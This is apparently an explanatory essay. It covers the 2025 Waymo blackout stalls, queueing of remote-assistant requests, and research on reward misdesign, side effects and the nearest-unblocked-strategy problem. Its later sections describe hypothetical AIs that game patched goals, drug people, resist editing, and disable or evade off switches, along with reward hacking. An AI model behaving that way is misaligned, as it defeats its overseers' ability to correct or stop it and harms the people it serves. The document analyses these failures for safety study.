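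Waymo released its numbers slowly. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that on 9 January a Waymo representative refused to give the commission the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later the company disclosed the number of stops and the main times. At the March hearing it still declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had for each car, or when it would have enough operators. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but it is unclear how many were working on the evening of the blackout.

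### A queue with twenty workers

An invented example can stand in for the missing numbers. Suppose 20 assistants are on duty and a request takes one of them a minute on average, so that together they clear 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After an hour 300 cars are waiting, and a new request has to wait

300 / 20 = 15 minutes

With fewer than 20 requests a minute, the same staff seem to cope well.

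| Requests a minute | Average wait for an assistant |
|---|---|
| 15 | about 2 seconds |
| 19 | about 45 seconds |
| 25 | 5 minutes after 20 minutes, 15 minutes after an hour, still rising |

The first two waits come from a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges in the 1910s, which assumes that requests arrive at random and independently. At 15 requests a minute, the delay would be too short to notice, but an increase to 25 a minute would produce waits of a quarter of an hour.

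Waymo's cars coped from noon until five. The company's filing did not explain why requests for confirmation surged when they did. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that the outage had lasted into the evening and that the cars were cautious at fully dark signals. Sunset comes just before five in San Francisco in late December and may have made the signals harder to read, which may be why the cars coped until then.

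A waiting car doesn't send a second request, so the backlog can never exceed the number of cars. But the queue stops growing only once much of the fleet is stopped in the street.

### Why the requests came together

On an ordinary day, one car's request about a broken signal is unrelated to another's request about a double-parked lorry across the city, so the total number of requests per minute stays fairly close to its average. In a large fleet the total varies proportionally less, so the company needs proportionally fewer spare staff. Suppose again that each request takes a minute, and that a company hires enough assistants to keep up in 999 minutes out of 1,000.

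| | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Average requests a minute | 1 | 100 |
| Assistants | 5 | 132 |
| Requests a minute if a blackout triples them | 3 | 300 |
| Result | staff keep up | backlog grows by 168 a minute |

The small fleet has five times the staff it needs on average, while the large one has only a third more than it needs. A blackout gives every car in the district the same reason to request confirmation within the same hour, so the requests are no longer spread out over time, and the large fleet has few spare staff to handle them. The cars follow the same rule in both columns. Waymo hasn't published how it sets staffing levels, but this pattern would fit its account of a check that worked in early deployment and in small outages but failed in a large one.

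Some stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, as Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, noticed in pictures from that night. A car at the back still can't move if an assistant clears it before the car in front. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* (2025), Smith suggests that this is hard to untangle when a company treats each car as independent, and that a poor system for sorting requests can make delays spiral. He was speculating about Waymo, but the effect would be large. If confusion on the street raised the average time to answer a request in the invented queue from 60 to 90 seconds, the 20 assistants would clear only about 13 requests a minute. With 25 requests arriving each minute, a request made after an hour would wait more than 50 minutes.

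Each stalled car did more harm than it would have on a normal evening, because the streets were already jammed and the emergency services were busy. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders. The city's Department of Emergency Management called it 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who had called for the hearing, compared this with the 30 seconds he said the law requires.

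A second well-meant rule kept cars on the road. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, told the hearing that the company's protocol is to make sure riders reach their destinations safely, so it did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service. This policy is sensible for a rider on a dark street, but it also meant that cars kept arriving at junctions where they might have to ask for help.

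### Warnings before the blackout

The day after the blackout, Smith called the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable", and he could point to two earlier documents.

One warning came in a report to the US Department of Transportation by an expert panel, the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (2024). The panel adopted the report on 13 December 2024, a year and a week before the blackout. It expected driverless cars at failed signals to make "unexpected stops in hazardous locations" when a power cut or heavy phone use had slowed their contact with human advisors. Smith (2026) quotes the warning in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, a letter to the US Senate. The committee had slow networks in mind, while Waymo had too many requests for its staff to handle, but either problem leaves a car waiting in a junction.

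The other was *Regulating Robotaxis*, an article by Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley. They had posted a draft by 12 October 2025, ten weeks before the blackout, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. The published version (Smith and Wansley, 2026) lists "overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews" among the problems that an emergency could bring. They want regulators to require companies to join simulated emergencies. They revised the article after the blackout, so the published wording alone does not prove what they had foreseen. But on 21 December Smith already described their call for planning in nearly the same words, so the draft probably contained it.

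Neither document required inside knowledge of Waymo. The company's own staff could have gone further and estimated the load. If 400 cars are in a dark district, each meets a dead signal every four minutes, and a car asks for confirmation at a quarter of them, then

400 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 25 requests a minute

Waymo must have had good estimates of all three quantities, and it certainly knew its own staffing levels. An operations analyst with those numbers could have found the problem in an afternoon.

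Smith reads Waymo's statement as an admission that it designed for individual signal failures and did not consider somewhat wider ones. This may be slightly unfair, because the company had seen its rule cope with small outages. It seems to have taken this as evidence that the rule would cope with large ones too, which is Merton's error of repeating what worked before in changed circumstances, including, in this case, the company's own growth.

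Waymo could not have known which substation would burn, or when, but it should have run a drill for a large blackout. It operates in a city that expects large earthquakes, and a drill takes little effort compared with the harm a delayed ambulance can do. Smith points out that the blackout affected only part of one city and that a regional power cut or an earthquake would be far worse. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), wants proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly.

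### One decision for a whole district

Waymo made two changes to reduce the queue. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, so that managers can respond sooner. In the hypothetical queue, 25 requests a minute produce a backlog of 275 cars after 55 minutes, but only 50 after ten. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there further evidence that a dark signal is dead, so they request confirmation less often.

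The second change is better because it deals with the shared cause of the requests. On 20 December, cars repeatedly sent requests to confirm essentially the same fact. Now one person can confirm it for the whole district. But somebody has to draw the region correctly and keep it up to date, since a signal inside it may come back on or a police officer may be directing traffic by hand. An earthquake would also produce requests about rubble and closed roads, which a blackout marker would not reduce. For those, Waymo would need more staff at short notice or a rule for cars that get no answer. For example, a car could turn away from the junction and park after waiting two minutes.

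Cars that request confirmation less often also lose some of the protection it provided. Waymo says its cars can recognise dead signals confidently in most settings, and the 7,000 crossings support this to some extent. But Waymo did not say how many of those crossings an assistant had confirmed, so they are weaker evidence about cars that cross without confirmation.

At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption and described better training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes Cooper as saying that "we did not perform well", and that the company now keeps a line of communication open for large events. City officials objected most to having become a roadside assistance service for a private fleet. The city can't regulate Waymo, because that power belongs to the state.

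Waymo's representative also told the hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers. If so, banning the cars would probably lead to more injuries than the blackout rule did. But the figure covers only crashes, so it would not include an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car. A good record in traffic also doesn't justify keeping a rule that fails in an emergency.

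### Regulators in 2026

Remote assistance became a political issue after the blackout, partly because so little about it was public. In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about it. He told the federal road safety regulator that they had refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, and asked for an investigation (Markey, 2026).

On 28 April, California approved new rules for automated vehicles, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They include new standards for remote staff, according to Sierra Daily News. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials may now also electronically ask a company to make its cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes. This rule also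 has an unstated assumption, that the cars can move, and a car boxed in by other waiting cars on 20 December could not have obeyed it.

On 8 July, in an open letter to the whole industry, the federal regulator NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders over the past several months. Some had driven into emergency scenes, some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had failed to respond to flares or traffic cones. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", the term that Cruise's chief executive reportedly used for his company's crash. The letter names no company and mentions neither the blackout nor remote confirmation, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) treated Waymo as the target.

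On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three of them had driven into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its commercial freeway rides in every market. The DMV cited repeated entries into construction zones, and there is no evidence that the blackout or Waymo's changes to the confirmation rule played any part. These cars went ahead where they should have stopped, which is the opposite of the mistake made during the blackout. Anyone who writes a reward function for a driving agent has to weigh these two mistakes against each other numerically.

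## Experts writing rewards and penalties for a learning agent

Most people who write reward functions choose the numbers by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, change the numbers and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. The researchers then watched 30 people use this method on a task small enough to check the results exactly.

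### Four numbers for a hungry agent

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a 4-by-4 or 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The obvious choice, 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, works.

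The participants were 17 PhD students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 master's students and a postdoctoral researcher from four American research universities. All had used or studied reinforcement learning in research, or had at least passed a course that covered it in depth, so some were experts only in a loose sense. They had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and they talked aloud as they worked. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

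The experts tried about four reward functions each on average. Although none of them needed to, 97% used reward shaping, which means adding rewards for apparent progress, such as not being thirsty, to speed up learning.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each person's final reward function. It was the right policy for 25 of the 30 participants when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16 had written a reward function that ranked some worse behaviour at least as high as the behaviour they wanted.

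The main cause was that most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One chose 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. The ranking is sensible, but the agent maximises its total reward, and it can collect about 0.3 a step by standing at the water and drinking. In the smaller grid, food in the opposite corner is nine steps away, and the agent's chance of arriving before it gets thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39%. An agent that keeps trying to reach the food spends so many steps both hungry and thirsty that, by a rough calculation, it averages slightly less than 0 a step. The best policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat, much as the delivery robot's best policy was to stay in its garage.

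Only 30% of participants remarked on how rewards add up over time, and doing so didn't always prevent mistakes. One participant warned that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty would keep it at the water, yet wrote a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state and had this fault when the food was far away.

Bad luck may explain some of the errors. The notebook placed food and water at random for each new agent. A third of the possible placements put them in opposite corners, so someone who trained four agents had about a 20% chance of never seeing this hard case. An agent in training also often falls short of the best policy, so a faulty reward function can appear to work. But anyone could have considered opposite corners without training an agent.

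Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants had fitted their reward function to one algorithm. Each had tried and rejected another reward function that did far better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the agent spent about 138,000 steps of a training run without hunger under the rejected function and about 1,000 under the chosen one. Participants had a reason to fit the reward function to their own algorithm, because their bonus depended on how well the two worked together. The fit still matters if somebody later replaces the algorithm and keeps the reward function. In a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions, changing only the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, almost completely changed their ranking.

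The 16-square grid shows that people who know how learning agents work may still fail to foresee what four numbers in a reward function will make an agent do. It doesn't show how often a professional team gets a reward function wrong, since such a team has months to check its work and colleagues to help. But a driving agent's reward function has more numbers, and nobody can calculate the best policy on a real street to check them.

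### Rewards that favour a crash over a parked car

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to automated driving, and examined ten of them closely. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked, which is clearly the better outcome. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven gave the crash a higher total. One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA. The reviewers calculated that it gave 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for a complete wreck. Including a couple of smaller terms, a crash halfway along a one-kilometre route scored 501 points and staying parked scored 0.

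For the two reward functions that got this right, Knox and colleagues asked how often the car could crash before parking became the better choice. If G is the total reward for an outcome and p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues about crossing junctions. The car gains 1 point for reaching the other side, and loses 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that pass. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing is about 20 m long and takes four seconds, and that a car that never sets off runs out of time after 20 seconds.

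G(success) = 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8

G(crash) = −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

G(parked) = −100 × 0.01 = −1

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

Driving therefore scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in six, or one collision every 0.11 km. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, the threshold was about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

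That comparison is somewhat unfair, but not nearly enough to explain a factor of 2,000. The human figures count only crashes reported to the police, and a simulator may count every bump. These cars also drove only in simulators, and one of the nine tasks was a racing game.

A larger penalty seems the obvious fix. If the penalty in the junction example is P instead of 10, driving is worthwhile only while the crash rate is below 1.8 / (P + 0.9).

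| Penalty for a collision | Highest crash rate at which driving pays | Distance per crash at that rate | A beginner that crashes on 5% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any, even a certain crash | | drives |
| 10 | 17% | 0.11 km | drives |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 11 km | stays put |
| 180,000 | 0.001% | 2,000 km | stays put |

With a penalty of 0.5, the car scores better by crashing than by waiting, because a crash ends the steady loss of 0.01. The penalty in the last row is roughly what it would take to hold the car to the standard of a drunk teenage driver. But an agent that has just begun to learn crashes all the time, so under a penalty suited to real streets it correctly learns to stay put and gets no practice at driving.

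Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection and suggest keeping two penalties. Designers set the true penalty according to how bad a collision is, and train the agent with a smaller one that rises to the true value as its driving improves. Designers could also start from a policy that can already drive. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty by expressing everything in money, since governments already put a price on small risks of death. (The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $11.6 million in 2020.) Raising the penalty also relies on the unstated assumption that the agent will improve fast enough, because it will park the car if the penalty rises too soon.

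### Checks that need only arithmetic

The two comparisons are among eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues drew up for reward functions. Other checks test for outcomes that the designers left out or counted twice, and for rewards that specify how to drive instead of what driving should achieve. At least 13 of the 19 papers had rewards of this last kind. One such reward penalised changing lanes, which also discourages a car from moving over for a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

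Most of the checks need no training runs, and a designer can do the crash comparison on paper in a few minutes. The checks exposed faults in published work, which is good evidence that they are worth doing. But the review did not test whether designers who use them write better reward functions. A comparison also reveals a fault only if someone thinks of the right pair of outcomes. Comparing a crash with a parked car would not have raised the question of what Cruise's robotaxi should do when a person is underneath it.

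*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that automatically searches for environments in which a driving reward is likely to go wrong and shows them to the designer. The most useful environments often looked easy. In one, the road had only two other vehicles on it, but the reward function led the car to crash. The search worked better than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty, but the tests used a simulated designer that already had the correct reward. A person would also have to recognise what had gone wrong.

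*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's own. It warns that the score may mislead if the person's stated preferences don't match what they believe. Many participants in Hungry Thirsty could probably have said that eating was better than standing at the water, so such a check might well have caught their mistake.

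### The written reward as evidence

Another approach is to assume that designers will leave things out. In the main example in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that crosses dirt and grass, but doesn't think of lava. A robot that follows her reward function literally may drive into it. With inverse reward design, the robot treats the function as evidence of what Alice wants, but as good evidence only for the kinds of terrain she had in mind.

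The method starts with a model of the designer. Let w be the weights Alice wrote, w* the weights that express what she really wants, and M the environment she was thinking of. Then

P(w | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[true reward of the behaviour that w produces in M])

In words, Alice probably wrote weights that give good results in M, and β measures how reliable she is. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w*, given what she wrote. Because M contains no lava, she would have written the same reward function whether her true weight on lava was −10, 0 or +10. The robot therefore can't infer that weight from what she wrote, and it stays uncertain.

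The robot then plans for the worst of the plausible weights. Suppose a shortcut over one square of lava saves two steps, worth 1 each. If lava has a weight of 0 in the written reward, the shortcut gains 2. With the worst plausible weight, −10, it gains 2 − 10 = −8, so the robot goes around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps that were 5% lava. Their robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had only 50 raw sensor values and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a program that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

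A robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. In one version of the method, the robot tries to stay where it is when uncertainty is high. A car that did this on a public road would stop and block the lane, so a method meant to prevent side effects could easily cause new ones. The method also needs a full solution to the planning problem and a reward that is a simple weighted sum.

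The Hungry Thirsty results support the central idea, since the participants' reward functions were much better evidence of intent when food was nearby than when it was distant. But the results also cast doubt on the model of the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers make fairly simple, independent mistakes, and list this assumption among their limitations, whereas most participants thought about reward in the same mistaken way.

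The robot can reduce its uncertainty by asking the designer to choose between pairs or sets of reward functions, picked to be as informative as possible. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), this did substantially better in test environments than the original method. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) instead gives a reward less weight where the agent's own value estimates disagree or the people who rated the behaviour do. It reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking (another name for specification gaming) with simulated raters. However, disagreement is a poor way to detect a side effect that every rater has overlooked.

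### Moving the rug

Designers can also wait for a side effect to appear and then deal with it. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe a robot that dirties a rug while pushing a box across a room, because its designers didn't consider how the box would affect the rug. Their method leaves the original reward alone and learns a separate penalty for side effects from people's feedback. The task still comes first, but the robot may do it somewhat less well, within a limit called the slack, to keep the rug clean.

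The robot sets the slack by planning its route twice, the second time without any action that causes a side effect. If the ordinary route takes 20 seconds and the best route without side effects takes 23, the slack is 3 seconds. If no such route exists, the user has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested several kinds of feedback in simulation, using the box-pushing robot and a car that splashed pedestrians if it drove through puddles too fast. Corrections, in which a person stops the robot and prescribes a better action, required the fewest examples but constant supervision. Demonstrations took less work but did not always remove the side effects, because the robot learned nothing about places the demonstrator had not visited. When side effects could be avoided entirely, doing so typically worsened task performance by no more than about 15%.

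Feedback works only if the robot can perceive what people object to. When the researchers removed floor type from the robot's model, the robot could no longer tell rug from bare floor and learned poorly. The method is also meant for tolerable harm, because the robot usually has to do the wrong thing before anyone corrects it. That is acceptable for rugs and for gulls in Boston, but not when a person is under a car.

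If a rug covers the whole floor, no amount of feedback will produce a clean route, but someone can roll up the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. The robot provides samples of its planned routes, and a person looks for the change to the room with the highest value of

harm before the change − harm after it − cost of the change

The robot then plans again. If the change makes the task impossible or does not reduce the harm, the person reverses it. The procedure never leaves the room worse than it started, but it may not reduce the harm to a level the user will accept. The paper cites Amazon, which covered skylights in its warehouses to protect its robots from glare. The procedure requires control over the robot's surroundings, and a robotaxi company has very little control over a city.

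### Language models as reward designers

Language models now write reward functions too, by the same trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods in which a model writes the reward as computer code, trains an agent, reads the results and revises the code. The methods performed about equally well, and most refinements to them made no clear difference. Earlier work had found that such rewards typically lead to far higher benchmark scores than the ones people write.

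A simulated care robot, trained on a reward from a language model, had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored at least 75% on the benchmark's main measure, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The main measure did not reflect this problem, although the benchmark's designers had thought about how patients want to be treated and included a second measure for human preferences, on which the robot scored poorly.

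People had written that main measure, so the flaws did not come only from the language model. In another set of tasks, a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 trained policies scored above 75%, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well.

Watching the robot is also an unreliable safeguard. When the raters judged from video whether a robot arm had completed its task, their ratings correlated fairly well with the benchmark (0.78), but for the care tasks the correlation was only 0.36. A viewer cannot see how hard a robot is pressing. The paper suggests that a language model judging from video will have the same trouble and should also be given measurements such as force and speed. Both raters helped write the paper, so the exact correlations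 are uncertain, but 3 kilonewtons on an arm is clearly too much force.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested whether a language model can discover a side effect if it gets a hint. In one small grid game, a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing the box straight ahead traps it permanently in a corner and earns 45 points, but only 35 on a hidden score that counts the trapped box as harm. A short detour earns 43 on both scores. The model played three rounds of three games and rewrote its own instructions after each round.

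When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only the visible points, it usually ended with a hidden score of 35, and it wrote itself a rule never to move away from the goal. When it also received an unexplained warning after each harmful step, it found the detour in two of three runs. Gemini 3 Flash found it in all three.

The warnings came from a program with access to the hidden score, so somebody had already decided that a trapped box was harmful. Gallego argues that flagging a harmful act is easier than writing a rule that prevents it. This seems right, since a householder can object to a dirty rug without planning the robot's route. But the warnings have to be fairly accurate. When at least 10% of the harmless steps also set off a warning, Claude's hidden score in this game fell back to 35. Claude's successful rule was also narrow, marking squares of one type as dangerous to enter from the north.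 A designer who writes such rules by hand has to discover each hazard first and write a separate rule for it.

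## Forbidding bad outcomes one at a time

Writing a separate rule for each hazard has another drawback when the agent is good at planning. If a bad plan scores highest on the agent's goal and the designers forbid it, the agent takes the highest-scoring plan still allowed, which is often almost the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made this argument on the reference website Arbital, where *Nearest unblocked strategy* presents the problem as foreseeable.

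Suppose an agent can choose among three plans.

| Plan | Score under the agent's goal | True value to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 |
| B | 98 | −95 |
| C | 60 | 55 |

The agent chooses A. If the designers forbid A, the agent obeys completely and chooses B, the highest-scoring plan left. This raises the true value by 5, whereas switching to C would have raised it by 155. A penalty of more than 2 points on A has the same effect as the ban.

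The agent ignores the last column, so B could be as harmful as A or worse. If B's true value were −150, the ban itself would cause harm.

### An AI told to make people happy

Yudkowsky's main example is an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness, defined by the state of people's brains. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. Encouraged by this, its programmers give it more computing power, which enables it to think of giving people heroin. The programmers notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin. As the AI gets smarter, they have to add more penalties.

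| What the programmers penalise | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Give them cocaine |
| The AI giving people other prohibited drugs | Invent a drug that isn't on the list |
| The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone | Build a separate system to administer heroin |
| Any machine forcing heroin on people | Pay people to administer it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | Advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily |
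| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Help landladies with the rubbish again |

All seems well until the AI is so capable that nobody can edit it if it resists. It then comes up with a plan to keep people happy by altering their brains to produce extreme amounts of natural opiates and looking after their twitching bodies.

The penalties get broader, but the goal stays the same. After the last penalty, the AI behaves well and would pass the programmers' tests, but only because it can't yet find a bad plan that scores higher.

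The programmers in the story have some advantages, since they can read the AI's plans in advance and the AI doesn't deceive them. But they are also portrayed as somewhat naive, because they respond to a plan to drug people by penalising a single drug.

### When a ban leads to a similar plan

Forbidding one bad outcome can lead the agent to another only if bad plans cluster near the top of its ranking, it searches widely enough to find them, and the ban doesn't cover them all.

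Bad plans often cluster because whatever gives one a high score also gives similar plans high scores. For example, heroin and cocaine both produce pleasure directly, so if an agent's plans are scored on pleasure, giving people either drug will score well. Designers also tend to discover a bad plan because the agent has chosen it, so they know that plans of this kind score well.

But an imperfect goal doesn't always favour bad plans. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is wrong by the same amount for every plan. The ranking is still correct, so the agent chooses well. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), choosing more strictly by score makes the outcome worse if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in true value.

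The broader each ban is, the fewer bans the designers need. Suppose 1,000 bad plans score higher than the best good one. If each ban removes ten of them, the designers need 100 bans. If each removes half of those that remain, about ten are enough. Either way, someone has to notice each new bad plan before the agent carries it out.

The argument fails where designers can check every option. An agent forbidden to play in the centre at noughts and crosses has eight other squares, and anyone can verify that none of them is equivalent to the centre. It also fails where designers can state exactly what they want. A chess program needs no list of bad moves because its programmers can define checkmate. Arbital adds that if an early chess program kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason, forbidding this might lead it to throw the queen onto the left edge instead.

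A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, recalls a real case involving Eurisko. This program, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front. The organisers made swapping slower from 1982. By Lenat's account, their changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile.

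Designers can catch some of these substitutions before deployment by rerunning the planner after each ban and reading its next few plans. If they banned A, they would see B immediately. But this check reveals only plans the agent can already generate, so designers would have to repeat it whenever the agent became more capable.

### Unforeseen maxima and patch resistance

Designers first need a ban when their goal turns out to favour something they didn't expect, which Yudkowsky calls an unforeseen maximum. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* explains that designers choose a goal because the best plan they can think of for achieving it has good results, but the AI searches a larger set of plans and finds one with a higher score and worse results. An AI told to produce smiles might turn all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. In the table of three plans, A is the unforeseen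 maximum and B is the nearest unblocked strategy.

In a 2009 talk, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gain in compression, which is how much shorter it can make its description of what it senses. He expected such an AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky suggested in the question period that it would instead build devices that encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros and later reveal the key. A million encrypted ones look like noise and take about a million bits to describe. With the key, a short program describes them, so the AI gains nearly a million bits, and it could do this repeatedly.

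A sceptical listener who asked what else would score well could therefore have foreseen the flaw. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook such options because they naturally search for plans they would like. This suggests designers should have somebody else, preferably someone who doubts the proposal, look for the unforeseen maximum.

Yudkowsky calls a problem patch-resistant if simple fixes mostly make it reappear in another form. One cause is that human values are too complicated for a short description, as in the happiness story. Another is that some bad plans serve almost any goal. An AI that would achieve less if switched off has a reason to disable its off switch. If its designers penalise disabling the switch, it may restart itself after shutting down, and if they penalise restarting, it may build another machine to continue its work.

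A problem may have a solution even if patching it one case at a time doesn't work. Early AI researchers tried to express in logic that a burglar alarm suggests a burglar unless there has been an earthquake. They kept having to add special cases. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities, made those special cases unnecessary.

### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

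A theorem about incomplete goals supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes, each of which a person would like more of. The person's utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if

C(s) ≤ 0

where C also rises with every attribute. At the limit, nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The robot's goal depends on only J of the attributes, with J less than L, and the robot keeps changing the world until its score is as high as it can go.

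If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is in its goal. That would raise its score, so the state could not have been final. The goal doesn't penalize the missing attributes, but they use resources that would raise the score elsewhere.

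In the paper's example, a system recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that the goal includes only revenue and engagement, that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the system starts with the values in the first row.

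| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Goal's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Pursuing the incomplete goal helps at first, because revenue and engagement were low. Past a score of 10, it does harm.

The harm here is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0. The main theorem gives the conditions under which every incomplete goal eventually brings utility down to any given level u or below, however low u is and whatever method the robot uses. For every u, the set of possible states with a utility of at least u must be compact, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. At least one attribute missing from the goal must also have a low enough minimum. Diminishing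 returns can create such a situation, since each further gain in revenue is then worth less and takes more away from everything else.

If the designers notice that diversity has collapsed, they can patch the goal by adding this forgotten attribute, but the theorem still applies as long as well-being is missing from the goal.

The result depends heavily on the robot pursuing its goal to the end. A recommender that stopped at a score of 10 would have done the best possible job. Real systems also often have room to improve some attributes before doing so worsens others. Tidying a warehouse, for instance, can also make it safer.

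Even a goal that includes every attribute people value can lead to a bad outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied goals that include everything people value but simplify it, as the philosopher Sven Neth had suggested. They proved that a goal that trades attributes off at the wrong rate can lead to the outcome people like least among those where no attribute can rise without another falling. In their example, a restaurant's AI has a goal that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

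Cross and colleagues also describe an AI that controls two railway switches. It values three of the four possible settings exactly as people do, but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so an AI could agree with people about 99.9999% of them and still choose a crash. Cross and colleagues prove only that such goals exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

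### Revising the goal in time

The simplest remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the robot hold constant every attribute missing from its goal. Any rise in its score is then a rise in true utility, provided the goal assigns the right value to the attributes it includes. But the robot would have to protect many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to achieve this with general penalties for changing the surroundings instead of a list of bans.

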